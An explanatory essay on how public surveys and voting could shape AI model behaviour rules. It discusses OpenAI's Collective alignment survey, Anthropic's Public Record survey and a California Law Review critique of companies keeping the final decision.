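In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI then asked a reasoning model to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of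 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Average agreement of 80 per cent could mean that everyone agrees with four rankings in five, or that 80 per cent of people always agree and the other 20 per cent never do. That 20 per cent would have a much stronger complaint than anyone in the first case. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides and that no single default will satisfy everyone.

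The rankings were advisory. Researchers and a reasoning model used them to propose changes to the Model Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI had some reason not to treat the rankings as binding, because participants judged one request at a time and had no occasion to consider risks such as large-scale political persuasion. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched their views, and it concedes that a highly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is continuing to invest in public feedback of this kind.

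In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Public Record survey of Americans' attitudes to AI. The survey found that people across parties, regions and education levels broadly want the benefits of AI, fear the disruption, and want AI companies to be accountable. Anthropic has also studied 81,000 Claude users. A company can learn what worries people from surveys of general attitudes, but these surveys don't settle whether a system should refuse a particular request.

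*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects that companies still make the final decision. Claude's constitution puts Anthropic above the businesses and individuals who use the model, and the article argues that the document is so thorough that it appears to settle questions the public should debate. Bachmann and colleagues also want the public to have influence much earlier, starting with the decision whether to build a system for a given purpose. If people disagree about how safe or unbiased the system must be before release, for example, each could name a minimum standard and the group could adopt the median, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

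A vote wouldn't remove the company's influence if the company still chose the participants, the requests and the four responses to each. But OpenAI has published its participants' rankings, so outsiders can check how much the voting rule matters by applying Borda, IRV and a Condorcet rule to the same rankings and counting how often the winning response changes.
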